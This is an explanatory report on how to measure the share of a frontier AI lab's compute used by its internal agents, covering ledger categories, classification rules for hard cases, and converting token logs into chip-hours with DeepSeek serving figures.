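# How Much of a Frontier AI Lab's Compute Goes to Its Own AI Agents

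## What it means to measure the compute used by a lab's own agents

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They use compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, to train new models, test research ideas and answer customers' requests. They also use it to run internal agents, which are AI systems that carry out work in many steps for the lab's employees, using tools such as a code editor. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that it was "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". The share of a lab's compute that internal agents use is one possible gauge of how far AI research has passed from people to machines.

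### Compute, training and inference

People measure compute in several units. A FLOP is a single floating-point arithmetic operation. A GPU-hour is one AI chip reserved for one hour, whether or not it is fully busy. Finance departments measure compute in dollars. Because labs mix chips of different speeds, analysts often convert a fleet into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power.

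When calculating what share of a lab's compute goes to its own agents, the total is the compute the lab uses. This can differ a good deal from the compute it owns, since some labs mainly rent chips from cloud companies, as Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the AI industry, notes in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, Epoch AI counts everything a developer uses for research, training and inference. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, it estimated that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

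Training produces a model by running a program through enormous amounts of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its output improves. Inference is running the trained model to get an answer. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often a word or a piece of one, and labs meter inference by the token. Inference counts as external serving when the request comes from a customer or a free user, and as internal when it comes from the lab's own staff or their agents.

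### One request, step by step

A researcher suspects that a small change to the training recipe would make a language model learn faster, and she asks an agent to find out. The agent opens the relevant files, which the model behind it reads as tokens. It writes new code, also as tokens, runs a quick test, reads the error message and corrects the mistake. It may start a few subagents to search other parts of the codebase. All of this is inference, on chips that hold a finished model.

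Next the agent submits a training job to the cluster scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips and records who ran each job, on how many chips and for how long. Suppose the job takes 64 chips for ten hours, or 640 GPU-hours. While the job runs, the agent itself uses almost no compute, apart from occasionally checking the log to see whether the run has crashed. When the job ends, the agent reads the results, compares the new recipe with the old one and writes a summary.

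Suppose also that all the agent's reading and writing took four GPU-hours. The request then used 644 GPU-hours in total, and running the agent itself took less than 1% of them. These numbers are invented, and for another request the agent could account for most of the compute. For example, an agent that spends a day looking for a bug may process many tokens and launch no training jobs.

These steps are now ordinary work at a frontier lab, but agents do some better than others. In its November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI reported that agents succeeded on their own 79% of the time when monitoring training runs and 35% of the time when launching them. So a person most likely still has to help with the launch.

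A larger public demonstration followed much the same course. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic gave nine parallel agents an open problem in AI safety in April 2026 and let them propose hypotheses, run experiments and share findings. Over 800 cumulative hours, the agents closed 97% of the performance gap that defined the task, whereas two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. The agents' work used roughly $18,000 in compute, or about $22 per agent-hour. That total doesn't show how much was spent on the agents' tokens and how much on the experiments they ran, which are different things to measure.

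### Two fractions

Call the compute that a lab uses to run its internal agents *A*. Call the compute used by the experiments, training runs and evaluations that those agents submit *L*, for agent-launched compute. Call all the compute the lab uses *C*. Then:

- direct share = *A* / *C*
- broad share = (*A* + *L*) / *C*

All three quantities have to cover the same period and use the same unit. If a lab uses 1,000,000 GPU-hours in a day, runs its agents on 40,000 of them, and those agents submit jobs that use another 250,000, the direct share is 4% and the broad share is 29%. Some work could fall under either *A* or *L*, such as an agent-launched evaluation that runs a model, so a lab needs a rule that counts it once.

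The broad share can mislead when reported alone. *A* is compute used by agents for reading, coding and analysis that staff would otherwise do themselves or leave undone. *L* is mostly compute that the research would have needed anyway. If the researcher in the example had submitted the job by hand, it would have used the same 640 GPU-hours, and the scheduler would have recorded her name instead of the agent's. If every researcher at a lab had agents submit their jobs, the broad share would rise sharply and the direct share would hardly change, even though people still chose every experiment.

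The denominator also matters, because several published figures resemble these fractions but measure something else. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that Codex, the company's coding agent, accounts for 99.8% of the weekly output tokens generated within OpenAI. This figure covers only tokens generated by OpenAI's workers and leaves out the compute used to serve customers and train models, so the direct share could be 2% or 20%.

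Agent hours are also a misleading measure of compute because an agent produces no tokens while it waits for a person to reply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September report that the November one updates, counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organisation by mid-August. Inc. Russia reported that Anthropic's ratio had reached six agent hours to one human hour by August, citing a company study. The same study found that 80% of the time in sessions with Claude, Anthropic's model, is spent waiting for a person to reply. The same caution applies to headcounts of agents, such as the roughly 30,000 that Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported were active on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August.

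Spending comes closer to measuring the numerator, the compute used by a lab's own agents. OpenAI says its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. Both figures value that inference at the prices OpenAI charges customers, so they don't directly measure chip use.

### Where the proposal comes from

Interest in how much compute a lab's own agents use grew out of a worry about AI research and development (R&D) that speeds itself up. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats highly automated AI R&D as a potential source of "major strategic surprise", but notes that experts disagree on how likely the extreme scenarios are. Both sides lack direct evidence. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* explains that full automation has been so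 hard to measure that forecasters have relied on proxies, including the growth of inputs such as compute and data.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes fourteen metrics to supplement the existing data. The paper argues that those data come mainly from benchmarks, which test what a model can do on set tasks, mostly in software engineering, and may not reflect what happens inside a company with its own codebase and frictions. Metric 12, the distribution of compute usage, measures how a company actually used its chips.

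The metric divides the compute of a frontier company, in FLOP, among seven activities:

- pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from very large amounts of data
- mid-training, an intermediate phase, usually on more selected data
- post-training, which shapes the model into a usable assistant or agent
- evaluation, the testing of models
- experimentation
- internal inference, for which the paper's examples are coding and research agents
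- external deployment, which is inference for customers

Internal inference divided by the sum of all seven categories is close to the direct share, but slightly broader because it includes employees' ordinary chats with models. Agent-launched compute has no category of its own. A training run that an agent submits is counted under experimentation, along with the runs that people submit.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (April 2026) partly fills that gap. It proposes that developers report how much compute they spend on experiments designed and coded by humans and how much on those designed and coded by AI models. Experiments are classified by who designed them, so one that a person worked out in detail counts as human-designed even if an agent launched it. By September, the idea had also appeared in a lab's own publication, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding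 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which names compute allocation as one of three measures the public should have. However, Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* describes this measure as the compute devoted to all AI R&D, which is much more than agents use.

### What Metric 12 could show, and its limits

When a lab shifts work from people to models, it uses more compute for internal inference. A rise in internal inference, especially relative to the compute that serves customers, could therefore indicate more automation. Chan and colleagues make the comparison with external deployment because a growing company uses more compute for everything. If a lab that uses 5 units of compute for internal inference and 50 for customers doubles in size and changes nothing else, the figures become 10 and 100, and the ratio stays at one to ten. If internal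 inference instead rises to 40 while customers use 100, the ratio has quadrupled, which growth alone does not explain.

The correction works only if external serving grows at the same rate as the company, and there is reason to doubt that it does. Anthropic's revenue rose about fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its cost of serving customers rose about 2.3 times, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The company also says in the filing that customer demand exceeds its available compute. When a lab is short of chips, external serving depends partly on how much compute management allocates to customers, so the ratio can change because of that choice alone. Chan and colleagues acknowledge more generally that the split between internal and external inference could depend heavily on market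 dynamics and investor demands.

Efficiency is the other confounder they name. If engineers find a way to run a model with half the compute, internal inference appears to shrink even though the agents do as much work as before. Comparing internal use with customer use partly corrects for this, because a saving that applies to both leaves their ratio unchanged. The correction is weaker when staff use a newer model that needs more compute than the public one, and according to CSET, labs often use new models internally before releasing them.

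Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of Metric 12 as moderate to high. They expect that labs already track compute meticulously to control costs and plan infrastructure; a pre-training run, for instance, needs months of planning and its own reservation of hardware. Sorting the uses into categories is the hard part, and they suggest using one classifier to tag the jobs submitted to a cluster and another to tag the logs of internal agents and chats. They made this rating from outside the labs, but what labs have since published supports it. OpenAI reported that, in the week after it restricted work on its Astra models on 7 August, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. Soni reports Anthropic's finding that, in a sample week in July, safety work took about 6% of its AI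 research compute, but 12% of the compute used for research that AI itself carried out. To calculate the second percentage, Anthropic must already have had some way of attributing research compute to AI.

OpenAI's August figures also show how quickly an allocation can change for reasons unrelated to automation, in that case a security restriction. Labs' figures may also be hard to compare, because labs organise research differently and may sort the same activity into different categories. Chan and colleagues consider the metric highly sensitive because it would reveal a lab's resources to its rivals, so they include it among the candidates for confidential reporting to governments. Like many of their metrics, it would register automation only after it had happened.

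Metric 13, the capital share of R&D spending, is the share of a company's total R&D spending, including salaries, that goes to compute. It should rise as machines take over work that people used to do. Companies could easily calculate it from accounts they already keep, so it has a high feasibility rating. However, a larger training run, more expensive chips or waste would also raise it, just as greater use of agents would. Metric 12 at least separates training from internal inference.

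The value of measuring the agents' share of compute depends on whether labs can define it so that two companies with different habits would put the same job in the same category. It also depends on whether labs can measure the share from the records they keep, including those that link an experiment to the agent that launched it. Finally, it depends on what people could learn from the share about the automation of AI research, since a price cut, a chip shortage or a security scare can change it too.

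## Dividing a lab's compute into categories

The usual division of compute into training and inference is too coarse for measuring the agents' share. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that a company uses a lot of compute before it starts training the model it will release. It runs experiments at various scales, generates training data with existing models and trains models it never releases. The division also groups internal agents with customers' requests, because both are inference, even though much of the agents' work is research.

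Even "training compute" can mean either the compute for the final training run alone or the compute for that run plus experiments. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* uses the first meaning. GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5, counting experiments.

### A ledger of chip-hours

A lab can avoid these problems by keeping a ledger in which every chip-hour appears exactly once. The ledger below is for a hypothetical lab that uses 100 units of compute in a month.

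| Line | What belongs on it | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | Runs that produce a model for release, from pre-training to post-training | 12 |
| Experiments | Trial runs of any size, including preparation for a final run | 48 (18 of them agent-launched) |
| Synthetic data | Text, code or other material that a model generates for training | 0 |
| Evaluation and safety monitoring | Tests of models, and models that watch for misbehaviour | 5 |
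| External serving | Inference for customers and free users | 28 |
| Internal agents | Inference for agents that work for the lab's staff | 4 |
| Idle or failed capacity | Chips that nobody reserved, and time lost to faults | 3 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the lab generated no synthetic data that month. Its employees' ordinary chats with models would need a separate category, but in this example there are too few to affect the totals.

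The line between final training and experiments depends partly on whether the lab releases the model. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending counts only the run that directly produced the released version as final training, and excludes the "derisking runs" that prepare for it. Denain and Wu also exclude models that a company never releases from final training. A lab may have to record a run before it knows whether it will release the model, so the practical rule is to classify the run according to the lab's plan at the start of the run and move it to experiments if the lab drops the model. When a lab releases both a base model and a version with further training, the base model's compute counts once, as in Denain and Wu's estimates.

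Confusing final runs with experiments has little effect on the estimate of the agents' share. Both count as research, so moving a run between them changes neither the total nor the research subtotal. Similarly, Epoch AI merged OpenAI's training and research spending because it didn't know how the company distinguished them.

The idle category covers only unreserved chips, broken chips and work destroyed by hardware faults. It is this narrow because much research looks like waste afterwards. An experiment that ran as planned still counts as an experiment, even if nobody learned anything from it. The hours that a researcher's reserved chips spend waiting between runs also count as experiments, since nobody else could use those chips.

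### Purpose, computation and who started the work

A lab could sort the same month's work by its purpose, by the type of computation or by who started it. All three methods are reasonable, but they produce quite different breakdowns.

Grouped by purpose, the invented lab's compute went mostly to research, which used 69 units. Serving customers used 28, and 3 were idle. Research here covers final training, experiments, evaluation and monitoring, and internal agents.

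Sorting compute by type of computation requires splitting the training runs themselves between training and inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Each attempt is a rollout, and generating rollouts is inference even though it happens during training. Suppose rollouts took 4 of the 12 units of final training and 12 of the 48 units of experiments, and evaluation and monitoring were entirely inference. Counting customers' requests and internal agents as well, the lab used 53 units for inference and 44 for training.

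By who started the work, customers account for 28 units, agents for the 18 units of experiments they launched, and employees for 51.

The month's compute was 69% research when sorted by purpose, 53% inference when sorted by type, and 18% agent-launched when sorted by who started the work. The 4 units that the agents themselves used are hard to find in any of these figures. Sorting by purpose counts them as research, and sorting by type combines them with all other inference. Sorting by who started the work attributes them to the employees who asked the agents for help.

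The ledger therefore sorts compute by purpose, with a separate line for internal agents. A lab can label each entry with the type of computation and its initiator. Adding up the entries labelled "agent-launched" gives the 18 units needed to calculate the broad share, provided the lab can trace each job to the agent that submitted it. Financial accounts lack this separate line. In Anthropic's accounts, as Tom's Hardware describes them, R&D combines training, research and any internal use of compute, so readers can't tell how much the agents used.

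### Rules for the hard cases

Most disagreements will be about how to classify a model running inside another job. Asking where the model's output goes helps settle them. The compute belongs to internal agents if employees use the output in their work, to a training run if that run learns from the output, to evaluation if the lab wants only a score, and to external serving if the output goes to a customer.

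Rollouts belong to the final run or experiment that contains them, though they can look like agent work. During a rollout on a coding task, a model may open files, edit them and run tests exactly as an internal agent would, but the lab uses the attempt only to adjust the model. Denain and Wu call reinforcement learning inference-heavy, so rollouts can use a lot of compute. If the invented lab counted its 16 units of rollouts as agent work, its direct share would rise from 4% to 20%, though its employees would get no more help.

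Labs also use models to grade other models. A grader's compute counts toward the category in which the lab uses the grade. A model that scores rollouts is part of the training run, and one that marks a test is part of evaluation. A model that reviews an employee's code before it is merged is an internal agent, since a colleague would otherwise do the review. A filter that screens customers' requests is part of external serving.

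The ledger counts models that monitor internal agents for misbehaviour under evaluation and safety monitoring. This choice is debatable, because agents that do more need more monitoring, and a lab could fairly count that compute as part of running them. But a lab that monitored its agents closely would then appear more automated than one that hardly monitored them. If the invented lab used 1 of its 5 units of evaluation and safety monitoring compute to monitor agents, including that unit in the direct share would raise the share from 4% to 5%. A lab could report the compute it uses to monitor agents beside the direct share.

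An agent taking a test counts as evaluation, even if the test is a copy of a real task from the lab's own codebase. A session is harder to classify when staff try out a new agent on live work and measure how well it does. It counts as internal agent use if staff keep the agent's code, because they would have had to produce that code anyway, and as evaluation if they discard the code after scoring it.

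When an agent produces training data, it usually uses compute in two places. Suppose a researcher asks an agent for a million math practice problems. The agent writes a program, checks a few samples and submits a large job in which a model writes the problems. The compute for the agent's own reading and writing goes under internal agents, and the large job goes under synthetic data with the agent-launched label. An evaluation that an agent submits likewise goes under evaluation with the agent-launched label, and counts towards *L* but not *A*. Subagents' inference counts towards *A* because they help with the original request and return their work to the agent that started them.

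Some training data comes from ordinary work. For example, an agent fixes a bug for an employee, and months later the lab trains a model on the record of that session. The session's compute stays under internal agents, where the lab already counted it, and only the later training adds new compute.

Staff in finance, law or sales use agents too. This work counts towards the direct share because they are the lab's own staff, but it is weak evidence of how far research is automated. The lab should label sessions by department and exclude the non-research ones when it compares agents with research compute. If the finance team used 1 of the invented lab's 4 agent units, the agents' share of research compute would be 3 of 68 units, or 4.4%. The 5.8% given below assumes that all 4 units went to research.

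The category depends on who uses a model and why, regardless of whether it has been released. If a lab lets a few outside companies try a model before its release, their use counts as external serving, even if they pay nothing. Use by outsiders whom the lab asks to look for faults counts as evaluation. When the lab's employees use the same model for their daily work, that counts as internal agents.

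Finally, an agent may monitor a training run. Chan and colleagues describe monitoring a large run as tricky work that involves rules of thumb and interventions on the fly. An on-call engineer would otherwise do this work, so the agent's inference belongs under internal agents, even though it wouldn't be needed without the run. The run itself stays under final training or experiments and doesn't count as agent-launched, even if the agent restarts it on an engineer's instructions after a crash.

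### Four percentages from the same month

With these rules, the invented lab can calculate four shares:

- The agents used 4 of the 100 units of all compute, or 4%. This is the direct share.
- They used 4 of the 69 units of research compute, or 5.8%.
- They used 4 of the 32 units of external serving and agent inference combined, or 12.5%.
- Together with the 18 units of experiments they launched, they account for 22 of the 100 units, or 22%. This is the broad share.

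The 4% figure is more useful for seeing how the lab divides its chips, because it covers the whole lab and can be compared with the 12% for final training or the 28% for customers. The 5.8% figure is better for judging how large a part agents play in research, because it excludes customers.

The 12.5% measures how the lab divides chips between its own agents and its customers, which is a pressing choice when chips are scarce. The agents' share of all inference, which also includes rollouts, evaluation and monitoring, is 4 of 53 units, or 7.5%.

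The 22% figure is most useful to someone worried about oversight, such as a security team that wants to know how much compute goes through agents. It doesn't show whether people or agents chose the experiments.

Other changes at the lab also affect the percentages differently. For example, the agents might do the same work in a later month while the lab rents more chips to either serve twice as many customers or double its final training.

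| Agents' share of | Original month | Twice the external serving | Twice the final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute (direct share) | 4% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| Research compute | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| External serving and agent inference | 12.5% | 6.7% | 12.5% |
| All compute, with agent-launched jobs (broad share) | 22% | 17.2% | 19.6% |

In both cases, a lab that reported only its direct share would seem to have become less automated. A reader who also had the ledger could see that the agents' 4 units hadn't changed. A lab that wants readers to be able to interpret a trend should therefore publish the amounts, or at least all the shares together.

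### Which chips belong in the total

So far the total has been 100 units, but a real lab has to decide which chips to include. Ownership is a poor guide, both for labs that rent their chips and for Google DeepMind, whose parent company owns far more chips than the lab can use. Epoch AI estimated that Google owned chips equivalent to about 5.0 million H100s at the end of 2025. About 3.4 million of these were running, since chips take time to install. About 1.6 million served DeepMind, counting those that handled people's use of its models. This last estimate is very uncertain, and the figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

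If, for illustration, DeepMind's agents used 4% of the 1.6 million chips, they would be using about 1.9% of Google's working chips and 1.3% of the chips it owned. Only the 4% is a share of the lab's compute, because Google rents out some of the other chips and uses others for products such as advertising.

A lab's total compute should include chips it rents from others and exclude chips it rents out. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Those chips now belong in Anthropic's total, and including them in the total for SpaceX's own AI lab as well would count them twice. Within a large technology company, it can be unclear which compute belongs to the AI lab. Epoch AI leaves out "core business" uses such as recommending advertisements, but says that it can't separate these cleanly from DeepMind's work.

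Partner-hosted inference is harder to categorize. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run other companies' models on their own cloud services, so a business can use Anthropic's Claude through Amazon without dealing with Anthropic directly. Epoch AI considers it debatable whether the chips that process these requests count as the lab's. The lab earns a smaller share of the revenue than it does from its own products, and it may be unable to move the chips to research.

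The two largest independent labs have accounted for these services differently. Anthropic pays for the compute, books all the revenue and gives the cloud company a share of it. Before 2026, OpenAI booked 20% of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's services and didn't pay for the compute. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, it has received none of that revenue. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting, so its total for Anthropic includes partner-hosted inference, but its total for OpenAI probably doesn't.

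Epoch AI estimates that the choice of whether to count partner-hosted inference could change the labs' totals by around 10% to 25%. For Anthropic, this inference came to roughly 10% of all compute in 2025. For OpenAI, Microsoft's hosting may have been as large as 25% of the company's own fleet. Epoch AI's earlier estimates, from May 2026, left partner-hosted inference out for both labs, and it thought that including it would add roughly 25% to each. The current totals are not defined the same way for the two companies, so using them as denominators would give shares that are not directly comparable.

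In calculating the agents' share, whether the lab controls compute is a better test of what to count than whether it pays for it. The share is meant to show how a lab allocates its compute, and a lab can't allocate chips that a partner controls, so partner-hosted inference should go on a separate line below the total. Adding 25 units of it to the invented lab's total would reduce the agents' direct share from 4% to 3.2%, and their share of external serving and agent inference from 12.5% to 7%. Their share of research compute would stay at 5.8%, so it is the safest percentage for comparing labs with different cloud contracts.

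However, a contract doesn't always determine who controls the chips. If Anthropic could move chips from a partner's service to its researchers, those chips would belong in its total. Anyone comparing labs would need the labs to disclose whether they can do this.

### Reserved time and busy time

A lab also has to decide whether to count the time for which it reserves chips or the computation they perform. Epoch AI counts the capacity available to a lab, even if some of it is sometimes idle, and doesn't model how busy the chips are. Spending can also include unused capacity. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity.

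Leaving out the invented lab's 3 idle units would raise the direct share only from 4% to 4.1%. More capacity goes unused inside the reservations. Denain and Wu explain that experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, whereas companies try to keep their chips busy throughout a final training run. Inference also uses a smaller part of a chip's peak speed than training does. In their cost estimates, they assume pre-training reaches 15% to 35% of peak speed and reinforcement learning 5% to 20%, although their appendix puts reinforcement learning at 1% to 10%.

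These differences can change the agents' share substantially. Suppose the invented lab's final training reaches 30% of peak speed, its experiments 20%, and its agents, external serving and evaluation 10%. Measured in FLOP, the direct share falls from 4% to 2.4%, while the broad share rises from 22% to about 24%. Chan and colleagues define their compute metric in FLOP, so a lab following their proposal would report 2.4%. Another lab with identical usage that month could report 4% from its cluster scheduler's records.

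Reserved chip-hours are a better unit for the ledger than FLOP because they measure what the lab gave up to run its agents. While an agent's model occupies a chip, nobody else can use that chip for training, however slowly the model runs. FLOP are useful for comparing how much computation was done, but a lab could raise its agents' FLOP by making their software more efficient, without giving them more chips.

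Chip-hours on different chips still need to be weighted, and H100-equivalents provide the weights. Epoch AI, in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), calculates them by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s on this measure, so a lab that ran its agents on 1,000 TPUv7s would record about 2,300 H100-equivalent hours for each hour of use.

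This weighting suits training better than running agents. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which also converts chips by their processing performance, describes the unit as most directly relevant to training and a strong proxy for inference. Peak speed doesn't measure how fast a chip can move data, which matters a great deal when a model generates text. Denain and Wu note that Nvidia's H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections, so they assume a lower rate of use for it. If a lab trains on one kind of chip and runs its agents on another, it should give the unweighted chip-hours for both so readers can see how much of the agents' share comes from the conversion.

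## From agents' tokens to a share of compute

To calculate the direct share, a lab needs to know how many chip-hours its agents used. But its serving system, the software that passes requests to models and returns their answers, mostly logs token counts. The lab can't convert these into chip-hours at a fixed rate, because a token can take many times more chip time in one request than in another.

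### One request through the serving system

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a test keeps failing. The agent calls a model many times, and each call reaches the serving system as a separate request. Each request includes the name of the model, a key that identifies the account and, usually, a label for the project.

The first call contains 20,000 tokens, made up of the agent's instructions, descriptions of its tools and the code it has opened. The model replies with 1,000 tokens. Most of these are hidden reasoning, in which the model works through the problem, and the rest are its answer, a command to run. The agent runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back, because the model keeps no memory between calls. If the conversation grows by 2,000 tokens each time, the fortieth call contains 98,000 tokens.

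Over the forty calls, the agent sends 2.36 million tokens and the model writes 40,000. Most of the input is text the system has already processed, so it can keep the results in a cache and process only the new part of each call. In this example, 98,000 input tokens are new and about 2.26 million come from the cache, so cached input makes up 94% of all the tokens in the log.

If the agent hands part of the search to a subagent, the subagent makes its own calls with its own copy of the instructions. If a call fails because the connection drops, the agent sends the same request again, though the chips may already have done part of the work. A log of only completed requests leaves out that lost work.

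### What the logs hold and what escapes them

Labs' customer documentation gives a good idea of what such a log contains. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* describes a service that counts tokens of uncached input, cached input, input newly written to the cache, and output. Customers can group the counts by API key, workspace, model, service tier and context length, and can separate standard requests from those in a faster mode. A sample record in Anthropic's reference pages shows 1,500 uncached input tokens, 1,500 tokens written to the cache, 200 read from the cache, and 500 output tokens.

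OpenAI's usage records have similar fields, but their input total includes cached tokens. For the forty calls above, OpenAI's input field would hold 2.36 million tokens, while Anthropic's field for uncached input would hold at most 98,000. Comparing the two labs would require subtracting the cached tokens from OpenAI's total first. Output counts need less care in the comparison. OpenAI explains in its help pages that reasoning tokens are one reason a response's visible length doesn't show its full token use.

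A lab also has to separate agents from ordinary chats. A May 2026 copy of OpenAI's reference includes a label for requests that come through its agents interface; the only other value is "unlabeled". An agent that calls the model without that interface would presumably be unlabeled, so counting labeled requests gives a minimum for agent use. Anthropic's listed groupings don't include subagents or retries, so a lab that wanted to count those would need to add its own labels.

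Usage and cost records don't always cover the same work. In Anthropic's service, the cost of running code appears only in the cost records, while Priority Tier, which has a separate billing model, appears only in the usage records. Requests from the Workbench, part of Anthropic's web console, have no key. The records can also contain errors. In the forum thread *Dashboard usage vs Prompt response usage not matching*, a customer reported that OpenAI's usage records showed no cached tokens for days when the individual responses had listed some. That is only one person's report, but the same error in the forty-call example would make 2.26 million cached tokens look new.

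Inside a lab, the larger gaps probably come from agents that never use the main serving system:

- **Test endpoints.** An engineer trying out new serving software may start a temporary server without the usual logging, and colleagues may point their agents at it.
- **Research clusters.** A researcher may reserve 64 chips, load an unreleased model and run agents on it directly. The cluster scheduler then records 1,536 GPU-hours a day under her name, probably as an experiment, and the token log records nothing.
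- **Outside tools.** If staff use another company's coding agent on that company's chips, the compute belongs in neither the numerator nor the denominator. But if the tool calls the lab's own model through a customer account, the lab's log will list its own employees' work as external serving.

A lab can find some of this missing use by comparing its scheduler records with its token logs. If the scheduler shows that some chips held a finished model for a week but the token log shows no requests to them, the lab should check what those chips were used for.

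### From tokens to operations

The first step in the conversion is to estimate how many operations the tokens required. A model's parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. When the model processes a token, the chip multiplies by each parameter in use and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. The usual rule of thumb is therefore:

FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

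The word "active" matters because many large models are mixtures of experts. Such a model keeps most of its parameters in separate blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion for each token, so the rule gives 74 billion FLOP per token. Counting all 671 billion parameters would overestimate the compute by a factor of 18.

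Zhao and colleagues also report that training DeepSeek-V3 on sequences of 4,096 tokens takes about 250 billion FLOP per token, which can be used to check the rule. Training takes roughly three times as many operations per token as running the model, because it also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. That implies about 83 billion FLOP per token for running the model, 9 billion more than the rule gives.

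Most of that difference is probably attention, in which a model compares each token with the tokens before it, so the work grows with the length of the context. In a sequence of 4,096 tokens, the average token has about 2,000 others before it. If attention takes 9 billion FLOP for that token, it would take more than 400 billion for a token at the end of the 98,000-token conversation, nearly six times the simple rule's total for a token. Some models compare each token with only a selection of earlier ones, which takes much less compute, so a lab has to make the correction separately for each model.

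Cached tokens should count as almost nothing under the rule, since the chips processed them earlier. They still use memory and compute, because the system has to store them and compare every new token with them. A small amount of compute also goes to tokens that nobody logs. For example, DeepSeek-V3 can draft extra tokens with little compute and check them in parallel, and the drafts that fail the check never reach the user.

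### From operations to chip-hours

The second step depends on how much of a chip's peak speed the work achieves. Denain and Wu use this formula to estimate the cost of training runs, and without the price at the end it gives GPU-hours:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chip reaches while doing useful work. It is usually the most uncertain number in the formula, and for agents it depends mainly on how much they read and write.

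A model can read a long prompt quickly because the chips process many of its tokens at once. This stage is called prefill. Writing, or decoding, normally produces one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters and the cached context from memory, but it does relatively little arithmetic with them. Zhao and colleagues explain that memory access becomes the main bottleneck, and much of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused.

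Serving systems reduce the waste by batching. They fetch the parameters once and use them to generate the next token for many requests together. *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory for AI inference, explains that large batches make better use of the chips, but that the memory for cached context grows in proportion to the batch. This is a particular problem for agents because their contexts are long. The cache for a 98,000-token conversation takes about 7 GB with DeepSeek-V3 and about 51 GB with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, according to Zhao and colleagues' figures. An Nvidia H800, the chip DeepSeek used, has 80 GB in total. A few long agent sessions can therefore take up the space of many short chats, and the chips then produce fewer tokens per hour.

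Mixtures of experts need even larger batches. The tokens in a batch go to different experts, so the system has to load more of the model as the batch grows. At large batch sizes, it may have to load nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters, according to Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025). A mixture of experts saves operations, but with a small batch it doesn't save a proportionate amount of chip time.

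Giving each user faster output also takes more chip time per token. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · B300 · Precision Comparison* gives results for R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, on Nvidia's B300 chip. When each user received 78 tokens per second, a chip handled 6,579 tokens per second with 4-bit numbers and 662 with 8-bit numbers. When each user received 143 tokens per second, those figures fell to 688 and 275. A million tokens would take one chip about two and a half minutes in the best of these settings and an hour in the worst, though the token count would be the same. If a lab gives its own researchers faster service than it gives its customers, the researchers' agents will use more chip time per token.

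Public benchmarks aren't enough to determine how much compute agents need. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, for example, tests single exchanges with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models agents' requests with either 25,000 or 128,000 input tokens for every 1,000 of output. A lab would get a better estimate by measuring the rates on its own chips with its own mix of requests.

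### A day of inference at DeepSeek

DeepSeek has published enough data to do the whole conversion for a real service. The data cover V3 and R1 for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the figures, and the front page of DeepSeek's *open infra index* (2025) confirms the processing speeds.

The models received 608 billion input tokens that day, of which 342 billion, or 56.3%, came from the cache. They generated 168 billion tokens. DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 nodes with eight H800 chips each, or 1,814 chips, for a total of 43,536 GPU-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the cost was $87,072.

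DeepSeek ran reading and writing on separate groups of nodes and gave an average speed for each. Dividing the tokens by those speeds shows how the chip time split:

| | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 608 billion, including cached | 168 billion |
| Tokens per second per node | 73,700 | 14,800 |
| Average number of nodes | 95.5 | 131.4 |
| GPU-hours | 18,300 | 25,200 |
| Tokens per GPU-hour | 33.2 million | 6.7 million |

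The two node counts add up to 226.9, almost exactly the average DeepSeek reported, so the speeds account for the whole day's chip time. Output was 22% of the tokens but took 58% of the GPU-hours.

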